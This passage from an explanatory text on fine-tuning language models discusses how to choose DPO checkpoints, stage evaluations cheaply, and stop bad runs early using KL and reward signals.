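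Even these few tests were useful, because they showed one variant's accuracy falling from 50.0% at step 600 to 45.1% at the end, which is probably a real decline. Two other variants gained 0.4 and 0.7 points over the same steps, although their evaluation loss had also been lowest near step 600. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that evaluation loss is a poor guide to accuracy. But with about 1,100 test questions, the two gains are well within sampling error, so the evidence against using the loss is weaker than they suggest. In their DPO runs, which lasted at most 300 steps, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on a development set.

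Testing in stages cuts the cost of evaluation the most. A developer can score all the checkpoints with a cheap reward model on a few hundred prompts, then use a stronger judge only on the two or three checkpoints around the apparent peak. Human raters need to compare only the finalists. The developer can generate the reference model's answers once and reuse them, and can use the same samples from each checkpoint to estimate KL, score the answers and measure average length.

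Stopping bad runs early also saves compute. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule that ends a run if its KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row, or if its reward keeps falling or stays at zero. The thresholds are strict to avoid ending promising runs by mistake. For DPO, the reward in this rule would have to be an outside score on a small set of prompts. KL growth alone is a weak reason to stop, since a useful policy also has to move away from the reference model.

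A developer with the budget for only two tests should test the final checkpoint and one from about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. If the earlier one scores clearly better, that is enough to show that the run went too far. If the final one scores clearly better, performance could still have peaked between them, but the developer knows that stopping at the earlier point would have been a mistake.
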